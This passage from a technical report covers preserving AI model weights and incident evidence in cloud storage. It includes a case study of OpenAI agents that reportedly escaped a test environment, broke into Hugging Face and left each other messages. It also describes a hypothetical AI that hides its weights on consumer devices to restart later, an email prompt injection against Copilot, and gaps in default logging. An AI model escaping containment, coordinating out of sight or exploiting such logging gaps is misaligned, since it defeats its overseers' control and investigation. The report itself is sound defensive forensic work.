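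That is a strong argument for keeping ordinary business records with two providers, but for a dangerous model's weights, a second provider adds more administrators, more keys and another place from which someone could steal them. Microsoft's vaulted backup for Azure blobs is a compromise that stores the copy in a directory that Microsoft runs and the customer can't reach directly. An intruder with the customer's passwords can't simply open that copy, but it depends on the same provider as the original.

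## Finding every copy of a checkpoint or dataset

A lock protects only the copies that people have found. The example checkpoint is stored in a bucket as 512 files totaling 5.6 TB, perhaps with a replica in a second region. Training software, caches and researchers have probably made other copies, which won't appear in a listing of that bucket.

### Where copies come to rest

Cloud providers now sell checkpointing systems that, like TierCheck, keep recent saves in the training machines' memory and send only some to object storage. AWS's *HyperPod managed tiered checkpointing* describes one, and the sample code in AWS's *Set up managed tiered checkpointing* saves to memory every 10 training steps and to S3 every 50. Over 1,000 steps, 80 of the 100 saves never reach S3.

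Google's system works similarly. A training job saves to a RAM disk, a part of memory that programs use like a disk. Another program copies the files to neighboring machines and backs them up to a bucket. Google Cloud's *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing* recommends at least 30 minutes between backups, so a cluster that saves 155 checkpoints a day would back up at most 48 of them. According to Google Cloud, only the local volume is visible to the training job, so an engineer who looks for checkpoint locations in the training code could miss the copies on neighboring machines and in the bucket.

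Routine maintenance can erase the copies in memory. Uninstalling Google's checkpointing driver removes the RAM disks, and Google's upgrade instructions involve deleting and re-creating the driver's configuration. The backups in the bucket can last much longer, because the system never deletes them and leaves the clean-up to the customer. Google Cloud's sample settings for a clean-up tool keep 24 hourly, 7 daily and 5 weekly backups, plus every monthly and yearly one indefinitely. With those settings, a checkpoint kept as a monthly backup could still be there years later.

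Caches hold another set of copies. Google's Rapid Cache keeps data on fast disks in the same zone as the machines that read it. According to Google Cloud's *Rapid Cache*, the cache splits files into 2 MB chunks and drops each chunk 24 hours to 7 days after its last read, depending on the customer's setting. One 10.9 GB checkpoint file makes about 5,450 chunks, and the cache may hold only those a program has requested. The list command in Google Cloud's *Create and manage caches with Rapid Cache* returns the caches and their settings but not the files they contain. After a customer turns a cache off, machines can still read its contents until Google deletes them, which happens after a one-hour grace period.

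Every server that runs the model for users holds the weights in its chips' memory, and often keeps a copy on a local disk so it can restart quickly. Forty such servers would hold 32 TB in memory alone. Engineers may also put a model in a container image, which bundles a program with the files it needs, or in a model registry, a catalog of models ready for use. Machines that have run a container usually keep their own copy of its image.

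| Place | Does a listing of the original bucket show it? | How long the copy lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training machines' memory | No | Until newer saves replace it or the machine stops |
| Training machines' temporary disks | No | Generally until the customer stops the machine |
| Shared file system | No, but the file system has its own listing | Until a person or clean-up script deletes it |
| Long-term object storage | Yes | Until a person or lifecycle rule deletes it |
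| Google's Rapid Cache | No; a separate command lists caches, not their contents | 24 hours to 7 days after the last read |
| Inference servers | No | In memory until the server stops; on disk possibly much longer |
| Container images and model registries | No, but each registry has its own listing | Until a person or clean-up rule deletes it |
| A researcher's own bucket | No, but that bucket has its own listing | Until a person or lifecycle rule deletes it |
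| Another company's cloud | No | As long as that company or its settings keep it |

Investigators usually depend on another company's cooperation to find the copies it holds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that outside investigators have no standard procedure for getting evidence from the company that holds a model.

### Listing accounts, buckets and snapshots

The search starts with a list of the organization's cloud accounts, including closed accounts and those of subsidiaries. An asset inventory, such as AWS Config, Azure Resource Graph or Google's Cloud Asset Inventory, can then list the buckets, disks and snapshots across those accounts. It doesn't list the files inside them, and it misses any account outside the organization, such as one a researcher opened with a personal credit card.

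The next step is to list the objects in each bucket. A direct request shows what is there now, but it is slow for buckets with hundreds of millions of objects. S3 Inventory produces the list as a scheduled report. According to AWS's *Cataloging and analyzing your data with S3 Inventory*, the report can include each object's size, version ID, replication status and locks, as well as the date a lifecycle rule will delete it. Somebody has to set it up for each bucket and choose whether it covers every version and every folder. The report shows where the weights are stored, so the team should restrict access to it.

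S3 Inventory reports come out daily or weekly and can omit recently added objects. If a researcher copies the weights into an unversioned bucket on a Monday and deletes them that Saturday, the copy will never appear in a weekly report, because those come out on Sundays. AWS recommends checking an object's current state directly before acting on a report. *Inventory Reporting*, from the AI cloud provider CoreWeave, gives a similar warning about changes made during a scan.

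A high-speed S3 storage class that suits training data had no such reports until April, when AWS announced them in *Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports S3 Inventory* (2026). Unfinished uploads are also easy to overlook. S3 receives large files in parts, and if an upload stops halfway, the parts stay in the bucket but don't appear as an object, so listing them takes a separate command. Nobody can download the parts directly, but someone with write permission could complete the upload and then read the file.

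Replication rules show where the service is sending copies today. Replicas stay in the destination bucket after a rule is deleted, so the team should also search the management logs for old rules. On AWS, the built-in Event history goes back only 90 days, and finding earlier changes requires a log that the company had already arranged to keep.

The team has to list the snapshots in every region and account, and check any recycle bins separately. A snapshot's entry includes the disk's ID and size but no file names, so someone has to create a disk from the snapshot and look for the checkpoint there.

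### Records of who read the original

Copies outside the known accounts don't appear in any of these lists. The team can find them only by working forward from records of who read the original, but those records often don't exist under default settings.

AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, records management actions such as creating a bucket. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, CloudTrail records reads, writes and deletions of S3 objects only if the customer turns that on and pays extra. The same applies to direct reads of a snapshot's blocks, so an intruder could copy a training machine's disk from a snapshot without the reads appearing in a default log. Objects in S3 Express One Zone need a separate setting, so a log that covers ordinary buckets may miss them.

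CloudTrail's Event history page doesn't show reads of objects even when CloudTrail is recording them, according to AWS's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear in my CloudTrail Event*. An empty page is therefore no evidence that nobody downloaded the weights. An investigator has to query the stored logs to find out.

S3 also offers server access logs, which are cheaper but less reliable. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that they are not "a complete accounting of all requests". Most records arrive within a few hours, but some arrive much later and a few never do. If a team turns these logs on during an incident, S3 may not log some requests in the first hour, and it can't reconstruct requests made before logging was turned on.

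Google Cloud's logs have similar gaps. Its *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says that logs of data access are off by default for every service except BigQuery. *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* adds that these logs never cover public objects, and that they omit the user's email and network address when a logged-in user downloads a file in a browser outside Google's console. They also don't record changes made by lifecycle rules, so they would have no entry for a checkpoint that a rule deleted.

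A complete log can show that a certain account read all 512 files at 15:20 from a certain address, but not whether somebody moved the files to a laptop or another company's cloud after downloading them. A copy made inside S3 is easier to follow because the request names the destination.

If nobody turned on logging, storage inventories may offer weaker evidence of when a file was last read. For objects in S3's Intelligent-Tiering storage class, the inventory can include a date that usually reflects the last read. CoreWeave's inventory also has a last-accessed date. These dates can show that someone read a file after a freeze began, but they don't identify the reader, and each new read replaces the previous date.

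Billing records can also reveal extra copies. At $0.02 per gigabyte a month, a second copy of the 5.6 TB checkpoint costs $112 a month, and a copy of the weights alone costs $16. A company that keeps 90 days of checkpoints, about 78 petabytes, would pay around $1.6 million a month and would not notice either amount in the total. The extra 5.6 TB would stand out in a breakdown by bucket, especially in a researcher's bucket that normally holds a few gigabytes. Billing records don't show copies on machines the company already pays for or copies that someone else pays to store.

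### Matching files by hash

These searches produce a list of suspicious files, often with unfamiliar names. The team can identify which ones are copies by comparing cryptographic hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. The team hashes each of the 512 original files separately and looks for the same values elsewhere, so it can also find a copy that contains only some of the files.

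Hashing everything would take too long. At 1 GB per second, one machine needs 93 minutes to hash the example checkpoint and about two and a half years to hash 78 petabytes. The inventory gives exact file sizes, so the team can hash only files whose sizes match. A training run usually produces files of the same sizes at every save, so size identifies the run, but the team still needs the hash to tell one checkpoint from another.

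S3's inventory includes a value called an ETag, which AWS says may or may not be an MD5 hash of the object's contents, depending on how somebody uploaded and encrypted it. S3 accepts at most 5 GB in one upload request, so a 10.9 GB checkpoint file has to be uploaded in parts, and its ETag then depends on the size of the parts. Two identical files can have different ETags if one engineer used 64 MB parts and another used 128 MB. A search for matching ETags can therefore find likely copies but miss others.

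Hashes of whole files also fail as soon as somebody changes the format, even if the model still works exactly as before.

| What somebody did | Does the file hash match? | How to recognize the data |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed or moved the files | Yes | Compare hashes |
| Joined 512 files into 64 | No | Load the model and hash each weight matrix separately |
| Compressed the files | No | Decompress them, then compare hashes |
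| Rounded 32-bit weights to 16 bits | No | Round the original in the same way, then compare hashes |
| Reduced the weights to 4 bits | No | Repeat the exact conversion if its settings are known, or compare the numbers approximately |
| Encrypted the files before uploading them | No | Obtain the key; without it, only size and logs offer clues |

Encrypting a file before uploading it prevents a search from identifying the copy by its contents. A researcher's bucket with 0.8 TB of unreadable data is suspicious, but without the key nobody can show that it contains the model. The encryption that a storage service applies on its own disks doesn't cause this problem, because the service decrypts the file before sending it to an authorized reader.

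Finding modified copies of a dataset requires hashes of its individual documents. Suppose a dataset has a billion documents and an engineer removes 10 million that contain personal information. The hashes of the large files would all change, but 990 million document hashes would still match. The document hashes would also stop matching if the engineer changed the spacing in each document or converted the text to tokens, the numbered word fragments that language models process. The team would then have to repeat the conversion on the original, or convert the tokens back to text, before comparing.

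### Model fingerprinting

Fingerprinting tests whether one model descends from another when neither the files nor the individual weights match exactly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count it as one way to record where a model came from.

The simplest version compares the weights directly. Investigators take the same matrix from both models, treat each as a long list of numbers and calculate the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For two random matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights each, the similarity typically differs from zero by only about 0.0002. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, usually changes the weights only slightly. A random change equal to 1% of the matrix's overall magnitude would leave the similarity at about 0.99995.

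The gap between 0.0002 and 0.99995 makes this a strong test for detecting ordinary copies and lightly fine-tuned ones, but someone who wants to hide a copy can defeat it. Reordering the model's internal units, with matching changes in the next layer, leaves its answers the same and can bring the measured similarity close to zero. Investigators would then need to compare properties that reordering doesn't affect. Unlike a hash, a similarity match identifies the family of models but not the particular save, because two checkpoints saved ten minutes apart have nearly the same weights.

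Investigators who can't get the suspect model's weights have to compare its answers with the original's. This is much less reliable than comparing weights, since two unrelated models may answer alike because they learned from the same public text. Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify findings based only on outputs as low-confidence. They also list measuring the uncertainty of some of these findings as an open problem, so a court has no agreed error rate for them. A match in behavior can justify requesting the weights, but it is weak evidence that someone copied them.

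### Copies and derivatives

An exact copy contains the same weights or data, even in another format. A derivative is a new model or dataset made from the original, such as a fine-tuned model, any later checkpoint of the same training run, or a filtered or translated dataset. A distilled model is also a derivative because it learns to imitate the original model's outputs, though it may share no weights with the original and may be a tenth of its size.

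Small files can matter too. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and save only an adapter, a set of adjustments that may take up a few gigabytes. The adapter contains none of the original model and is useless without it, so freezing every copy of the original also disables the adapter. Investigators may still want to preserve the adapter.

A freeze order that covers "the model" does not settle any of this. The table shows how four more precise wordings would apply to the same files.

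| The order covers | 16-bit copy in another bucket | Later checkpoint of the same run | Fine-tuned model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files with the listed hashes | Only if its hashes are listed | No | No | No |
| The weights, in any format | Yes | No | No | No |
| The weights and any model trained from them | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| All of these and any model trained on their outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

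The narrowest wording is easy to check, but anyone can get around it by saving the weights in a different format. The broadest wording could stop much of an AI company's work, because companies often use one model's outputs to train the next. An order could also set different rules for each group, for instance by blocking all use of exact copies but only forbidding the deletion of derivatives.

Finding derivatives depends mainly on training records, because a hash won't find a fine-tuned model and comparing weights won't find a distilled one. Useful records include the settings file that names the starting checkpoint, the log of a job that read it, and the source listed for a dataset of generated text. A dataset's derivatives include the models trained on it. Membership inference, which tests whether a model learned from a particular example, can sometimes support the written evidence.

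### What a search can prove

The team can check its results by comparing the reads of the original with the copies it has found. Suppose the logs show 14 complete downloads of the 0.8 TB weights, or 11.2 TB in total, and the team traces all 14 to inference servers and one researcher's bucket. The provider's usage report for the same period shows 12 TB. AWS says that usage reports can include requests missing from the access logs, so the other 0.8 TB may be one more complete download that wasn't logged, or many failed or partial ones. The storage records can't show which, but the team can ask the people who had access at the time.

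Even if the totals agree, they cover only reads from that bucket. Someone could have copied the weights from an inference server or a snapshot instead. Organizations can also miss copies in their own systems. OpenAI found another checkpoint six days after the weights of the same model family were reportedly locked down.

With a careful search, the team can therefore account for every copy it knows of and every read in its logs, but it can't prove that no other copy exists. Its report should name the accounts it searched and the periods without logs.

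## The order of steps in a freeze

A team has to freeze the copies it knows about before the search for others is complete, because expiry rules, training jobs and clean-up scripts keep running during the search. It can then freeze other copies as it finds them. The order matters because the steps can interfere with one another. For example, a hold can interrupt replication, and a block on writes can stop someone from restoring a deleted file.

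### A default sequence

The following order suits an incident in which nobody appears to be stealing the weights and the model isn't causing harm.

1. Capture the volatile state, meaning anything that exists only in memory. The team lets the current checkpoint save finish, pauses the training job and copies out the newest checkpoints, along with any prompts and tool results missing from the logs. No later step can recover these.
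2. Suspend automatic deletion, including lifecycle rules, snapshot schedules, backup expiry and the training software's own clean-up tools. This costs only storage space and doesn't disrupt any program, so a second person can do it during step 1.
3. Block deletion, then writes. The first block should cover objects, versions, snapshots, buckets and encryption keys. If the team also turns on versioning, a new save can't overwrite an old one, so the block on writes can wait until step 1 is complete and the system's logs have somewhere else to go.
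4. Block reads, except by investigators and the replication service. Reading doesn't alter the stored files, so this can come fourth unless theft is a danger.
5. Settle replication. The team lets the copy finish if it controls the destination and otherwise stops it. This comes before the holds because they can make replication fail.
6. Recover deleted files and snapshots that are still in their grace periods. Anyone with permission can read or delete a restored file, so the blocks should already be in place. The account that does the restoring needs an exception from the block on writes.
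7. Apply holds. Anyone who can edit permissions can reverse steps 3 and 4, while removing a hold takes a separate permission. At this point, one pass also covers the restored files.
8. Copy a reference set to a separate account, so that the evidence survives if someone takes over or closes the original account. The files have stopped changing by now, so the copy will match them.

A deadline can change this order. Google's bulk restores can take an hour or more to begin, so if a deleted checkpoint expires in three hours, the team should restrict access to its bucket and start restoring it right away. If an intruder may control an administrator's account, the team should place holds on the most important files at once, even if this leaves some replicas incomplete.

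Blocking reads on a bucket doesn't stop servers that have already loaded the model. The team has to shut those down separately, after saving their logs and any requests in progress.

Scripts prepared in advance make the first steps faster. AWS's *Automated Forensics Orchestrator for Amazon EC2* describes a tool that captures the disks and memory of chosen servers and isolates those servers. AWS says it can cut the time to collect and process evidence to minutes. But some tools also need preparation. The scripts in AWS's *Automate incident response and forensics* use AWS's command-line program, and if a server lacks it, they download and install it during the incident. This alters the machine under examination and requires an internet connection, which the team may have just cut.

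### Which evidence disappears first

In step 1, a team often has to choose what to capture, because it can't capture everything in memory at once. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's nine-layer ranking gives an order for collecting evidence from an AI system, starting with the most short-lived.

| Rank | Evidence | What recovery depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the AI chips | Usually, recording tools installed before the incident |
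| 2 | Context window: all the text given to the model for one response | Logging or interception at the time of the request |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | A network capture already running |
| 4 | Memory of the host servers | Ordinary memory forensics, which doesn't yet handle AI software well |
| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Whether somebody had turned logging on |
| 6 | Retrieval stores: collections of documents that the model looks things up in | A dated snapshot, taken before the documents change |
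| 7 | An agent's stored memory and its records of tool calls | Whether the agent's software keeps them |
| 8 | Checkpoints and weights | Access to the developer's storage |
| 9 | Training data and records of the training process | Usually, the developer's cooperation |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose this order but haven't tested it in real investigations. They call the workflow built on it "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". They also note that the people who first notice the harm often can't get the evidence most useful for explaining an incident, such as weights and training data.

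The ranking puts checkpoints eighth because they are stable once they reach long-term storage, but a checkpoint in a training machine's memory may last only minutes before a newer save replaces it. *Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), an older guideline for internet engineers, ranks evidence by where it is stored, from processor registers and memory through temporary file systems and disks to archives. A team can use both lists, treating a checkpoint in memory as urgent and one in a locked bucket as safe for now.

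### When to cut access first

The default sequence leaves reads open during the first three steps. At 10 gigabits per second, someone could copy the 0.8 TB of weights five times during an hour spent capturing memory. The team should block reads and outgoing connections first if someone may be copying the weights or if the model is attacking other systems. Cutting access is also safer if the team can't rule these out within a few minutes, because nobody can recall leaked weights.

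Security teams have long had to make this choice. AWS's *Containment* lists criteria for making it from a guide by the US standards agency NIST, including the potential damage, the need to preserve evidence, the effect on services and how long the measure will last.

How much evidence the team loses depends on what it cuts.

| Action | Evidence lost |
|---|---|
| Blocking reads in storage | Little, though programs that need the files may crash |
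| Disconnecting the machines from the network | Traffic in transit and replies from outside tools; memory survives while the programs keep running |
| Cutting the power | The first four layers in the ranking, temporary disks, and checkpoints held only in memory |

With the sample settings in AWS's tiered checkpointing system, a power cut could destroy the four newest checkpoints. A cluster that saves a checkpoint every 9.3 minutes and backs up every 30 minutes could lose three.

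Disconnecting the machines is usually the better first move, but Brezinski and Killalea warn that it may trigger a "deadman switch", a program that reacts when it goes offline. According to an older training paper published by GIAC, a security certification body, an attacker may leave such a switch to destroy the evidence. The team can reduce this danger by blocking deletions in the storage service just before disconnecting anything. A program on the training machine can't override that block without an administrator's credentials, though it can still wipe the machine's memory and temporary disks.

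Milder measures may be enough when the harm comes from users' requests. *Deployment corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to dangerous models already in use, suggests blocking particular users, limiting how many outputs the model can produce per hour or restricting its features. These measures keep the servers running, so the team has more time to collect evidence from server memory.

### Hashes, manifests and chain of custody

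Once the files have stopped changing, the team writes a manifest that lists every preserved file with its location, size, version and cryptographic hash. Anyone can later check whether a file has been altered by hashing it again and comparing the result with the manifest.

Someone who can change both the files and the manifest could still hide an alteration, so the team should sign the manifest. The signer creates a digital signature for the manifest with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if somebody changes even one character of the manifest. The signature doesn't prove when it was made, so it helps to send a copy to an outside party the same day.

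That party doesn't need access to the model. SHA-256 produces 32 bytes per file, so the hashes of a 512-file checkpoint take up 16 kilobytes. A regulator could keep them for years and then check whether the developer's files still match.

A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since somebody hashed it. If an employee altered the weights an hour before the hashing, the manifest would record the altered version. Microsoft therefore advises customers to hash a snapshot of a cloud PC as soon as it reaches their storage account.

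At 1 GB per second, this takes one machine 93 minutes for the example checkpoint, and 64 machines at that speed each could finish in about a minute and a half. For 300 checkpoints, one machine would need 19 days and 64 machines a little over seven hours.

Hashing also reads every file and can replace the last-access dates in a storage inventory, so the team should save the inventory first. Brezinski and Killalea similarly warn about file-copying programs that change the access time of every file on a disk.

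The chain of custody records who handled the evidence. Each entry should give the time, person, files, action and reason, including for steps that destroyed something. If an engineer cut the power at 14:05 to stop an attack, investigators need to know that the engineer knowingly gave up the contents of memory.

Microsoft describes an example procedure for freezing a server's disks. The security team has its own Azure subscription, which other staff can't use. An automated script takes snapshots of the disks, copies them to a container under legal hold and makes a temporary second copy of each to calculate its hash. It stores the hashes and the disks' encryption keys in a separate key vault and deletes the temporary copies. Only two people on the team can change permissions. When investigators need a disk, one of the two creates a read-only link that expires after eight hours and works only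 from the investigators' network addresses.

This procedure has two weak points. The script hashes the temporary copy, so an error in copying it to the protected container could go unnoticed until somebody hashes the protected copy too. The same team also controls the evidence and the hashes, which is a good reason to send a signed manifest outside the company.

Automating the capture doesn't make the results admissible in court. AWS says its framework for automated capture isn't meant to produce electronic evidence, and Microsoft tells readers to check its procedure with their lawyers. AWS's *Collect and analyze forensic evidence* describes a sound forensic process as consistent, repeatable and customary, meaning it follows documented steps, gives the same result each time and is in wide use. Hashing a checkpoint easily meets this standard, but rerunning the model may not.

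### What investigators need to run the model again

A frozen checkpoint lets investigators load the same model, but the model's behavior also depends on the system around it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses a definition of an AI system that includes the weights, retrieval databases and certain prompts. The table below draws on the lists in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) and *FALC* by Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), a catalog of evidence AI systems leave behind.

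| What to preserve | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Code around the model | It assembles the prompts, filters the outputs and passes commands to tools |
| Configuration | It records the model version and the settings for randomness |
| System prompt and users' prompts | The model responds to these, and they may contain the cause of the incident |
| Retrieved documents and agent memory | Somebody may have changed them since |
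| Tools, with their versions and state | The same command can have a different effect on a changed website or database |
| Logs and reasoning records | They show what happened, for comparison with the new run |
| Keys | Encryption keys open the files; access keys show which systems the model could reach |

The team should preserve encryption keys in working order but revoke the access keys that an AI agent used, keeping a record of what each one allowed.

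Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The model's weights alone couldn't explain the incident because they would hold no trace of the email. To find out why the attack worked, investigators would need the email, the prompts built from it, the model's reasoning and outputs, and the history of changes to Copilot's defenses.

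Logs can also expire long before a checkpoint does. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed with some approved customers to store nothing by default. If a freeze covers the weights but not the log retention setting, the record of the incident could be deleted within a month.

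Investigators with good logs can reconstruct events without running the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a July 2026 break-in by an AI agent at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Eleven days after disclosing the break-in, Hugging Face published a reconstructed timeline of roughly 17,600 of the agent's actions.

Even a complete set of files may not reproduce the model's behavior. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word fragment, and the software usually picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely fragments, and a number called the seed determines the random choices. Investigators who have the temperature and seed can come close to repeating a response, but differences in hardware or in how the server groups requests can still change how the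 calculations are rounded and, eventually, the words. These differences add up for agents, and *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the AI assistant OpenClaw, found that the same request can lead to different tool choices and leave different traces.

This makes a failed attempt to reproduce an incident weak evidence that the incident didn't happen. If a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 runs, 100 runs have less than a 10% chance of showing it even once. Investigators would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance.

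They should do these runs on isolated machines and replace the tools with recorded or simulated ones, because a successful reproduction could otherwise repeat the harm. If the developer updated the model after the incident, they also need proof that they have the version involved in the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated record that links a behavior to the exact model, configuration and retrieved documents that produced it. No established system does this yet.

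### Freezing copies in place or gathering them

The team can leave the frozen copies where it found them, or gather the evidence into a few sealed stores and erase the rest. Freezing in place is faster and keeps details such as version IDs, creation times and access lists, which show how each copy came to be there. It also avoids making new copies of dangerous weights. But every bucket, disk and registry needs its own permissions and monitoring, and a single administrator whose access the team overlooked could expose the model.

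Some copies, such as those in server memory and caches, can't be preserved in place, so the team must either copy the data out or let it disappear.

Gathering the copies leaves fewer places to guard and is affordable for a limited number of checkpoints. At the $0.02 per gigabyte a month in Google's 2024 example, the storage costs would be as follows.

| What the team keeps | Size | Cost per month |
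|---|---|---|
| 300 full checkpoints, one copy | 1.68 PB | $33,600 |
| 300 full checkpoints, two copies | 3.36 PB | $67,200 |
| 16-bit weights only, one copy | 0.24 PB | $4,800 |

Prices vary by region and storage class, and these figures exclude the cost of moving and reading the data. At 155 saves a day, 300 checkpoints cover less than two days of training, so for a longer run the team has to choose which saves to keep.

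The main danger of gathering is that the team may erase something it later needs. Two files with the same hash contain the same data, but a copy in a researcher's private bucket is also evidence that someone put it there, and the bucket's settings and logs may matter more than the file.

A reasonable compromise is to freeze everything in place first and gather the copies later. The team makes two sealed copies, checks both against the manifest and saves the metadata and logs for every other copy. If the investigators agree, it then erases the exact duplicates, but it keeps any file whose hash doesn't match. Grace periods, retention locks and the provider's disaster backups can delay the final erasure by months or years.

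### Whether to destroy dangerous weights

Some people would go further and destroy every copy, including the sealed ones. The case for this is strongest for a model that has worked against its operators. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that containing such a system isn't enough, because lifting the containment would bring back the original danger. He describes a hypothetical AI that splits its weights among consumer devices and leaves behind a program that monitors the news and restarts the model when it detects that people are relaxing their precautions.

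Sealed weights also have to stay secure for as long as they exist. An investigation could last years, during which staff leave, companies merge and attackers find new weaknesses. A single theft would be enough to leak the weights, a risk that destroying them would remove.

But destroying the sealed copies wouldn't remove the hidden ones in Gruetzemacher's example, and it would make converted or fine-tuned versions harder to identify, because investigators would have no original weights to compare them with. Gruetzemacher himself accepts that a system may survive in a contained state during the first phase of a response, so his approach leaves time to examine it.

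If a developer destroys a model's weights, investigators also cannot examine them with better methods later. Staeves and colleagues concluded that forensic experts can obtain a model and its checkpoints with established methods, but need new ones to determine the model's intended purpose and capabilities. The developer may also have an interest in the investigation's outcome, since the weights could show that its training caused the harm.

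As a middle course, the developer can encrypt the sealed copies, store them offline and split the key into five parts, any three of which can rebuild it. If the developer, a regulator and three independent experts hold one part each, the developer can't open the files alone. The holders can later make the weights unreadable by destroying any three parts, provided nobody has kept the whole key or an unencrypted copy. But losing three parts by accident would also make the evidence unreadable.

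Sealing the copies is usually a better first step than destroying them immediately, because the parties can still destroy the weights afterward. Erasing the model may be better if nobody can keep the sealed copies secure, for example because an intruder controls the developer's administrator accounts and is about to take the weights. In that case, the team should save the manifest, logs and configuration first, so that investigators can at least study what the model did.

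### What AI emergency plans say about evidence

Plans for a loss of control over AI concentrate on detecting and stopping the system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, recommends that AI developers prepare "rapid and flexible" containment measures and practice their procedures for escalating an alarm. It also recommends that governments strengthen the protection of model weights and consider making incident reports mandatory. None of the recommendations in RAND's published summary concerns preserving evidence, although a regulator would need evidence to check an incident report.

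Gruetzemacher's executive summary also omits evidence preservation. It covers containment, neutralization, recovery and resilience, and calls for using the lessons of an incident to improve the next response, but it doesn't mention preserving the material needed to learn those lessons. His framework closely follows the stages in NIST's guide to computer security incidents. That guide includes evidence preservation among its criteria for choosing a containment strategy, so AI planners could easily adopt that criterion.

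*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes seven warning signs and a scale from level 0 to level 5. Level 4 includes evidence that an AI system is strategically concealing something. Showing concealment would require logs, prompts and reasoning records, but the summary gives no steps for keeping them. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published the framework, also ran two exercises in 2025 that simulated a loss of control at an AI company. It concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind the models' capabilities.

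Guides for security staff focus more on evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that ordinary incident plans rely on evidence being in familiar places such as system logs and disk images, which often isn't true for AI. A runbook on DZone, a website for software developers, reserves the first hour for a freeze, in which teams save the weights, system prompts, configuration and randomness settings before they return to an earlier version of the model. Containment begins only in the second hour, which is reasonable when a chatbot is giving bad advice but too late when someone is stealing the model's weights.

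*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) comes closest to combining the two approaches. This early proposal, posted on a discussion forum, makes preserving evidence the top priority for the first six hours. During that time the developer would secure its logs, record the model versions, restrict access and pause use of the model where possible. The proposal doesn't cover replicas, backups or expiry rules, and it sets no date or procedure for deciding when the developer may delete the preserved evidence.

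## How OpenAI locked down its checkpoints in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 describes what the company did with the stored data, including the checkpoints of the unreleased research model behind most of the activity. The report covers the main steps of a freeze but omits most of the storage settings that determine whether evidence survives.

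### What OpenAI did with the stored data

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 5 | OpenAI took a compromised server offline and preserved its storage |
| July 6 | A rebuilt server came online |
| July 19 | An alert at 12:03 UTC began the main response; staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| By July 20 | OpenAI saved files that the agents had stored in an outside account |
| By July 23 | The model family's workloads were reportedly shut down and its weights locked down |
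| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it |
| July 29 | OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint of the same family |
| No date given | OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed "available copies" from their original locations and began rekeying |

The server that OpenAI took offline on July 5 supplied software packages to the agents, which had also used it to leave each other messages. A replacement was running less than five and a half hours after responders opened a security incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the replacement started with an empty cache, so the earlier messages disappeared from the live system. The preserved storage may still hold them. OpenAI's timeline includes a file that agents wrote to the old server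 on April 20, which suggests that OpenAI's investigators could still read some of the old records.

Saving files before removing them helped OpenAI two weeks later. The agents had stored data in a customer's account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI preserved the files when it took them out of public view, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, which helped show that the companies were investigating the same incident.

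Other evidence may not have survived the clean-up. OpenAI reimaged the compromised machines it knew of, replacing the contents of their disks with a clean system, and began rebuilding the affected database and storage. It doesn't say whether anyone captured the machines' memory or took disk snapshots first. On July 19, the agents had also gained access to a cloned disk from one of OpenAI's servers. The timeline lists the deletion of agent-created disks at 17:11, 26 minutes before staff began stopping the tests, but not who deleted them or whether anyone kept a copy.

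### How the lockdown compares with a full freeze

Of the four conditions of a freeze, OpenAI's account gives the most support for the block on reads.

| Condition | What OpenAI reports | What remains unstated |
|---|---|---|
| No unauthorized reads | Restricted storage, encryption and no access for researchers | Who still has access, and whether it covers every copy |
| No writes | An end to training on July 25 | Whether anyone can still overwrite the stored files |
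| No deletion | Removal of copies from their original locations | Whether the remaining copies have a retention lock or legal hold |
| No automatic expiry | Nothing specific | Whether anyone suspended lifecycle rules, snapshot schedules and backup expiry |

OpenAI doesn't define "locked down", so the phrase could mean anything from a change in permissions to an irreversible lock. Stopping the training job removed one program that could have overwritten the checkpoints, but other programs or administrators might still have had write access.

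The phrase "available copies" also doesn't rule out other copies that researchers couldn't open directly. OpenAI doesn't mention disk snapshots, replicas in other regions or backups of the weights. Copies deleted from a research bucket might still be recoverable during a soft-delete period. Moving the main copy to restricted storage wouldn't affect those deleted copies or a snapshot of a training machine's disk.

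OpenAI also doesn't say whether it made a manifest, compared hashes or saved the access lists before removing the copies, so the record of how each copy got there may be lost.

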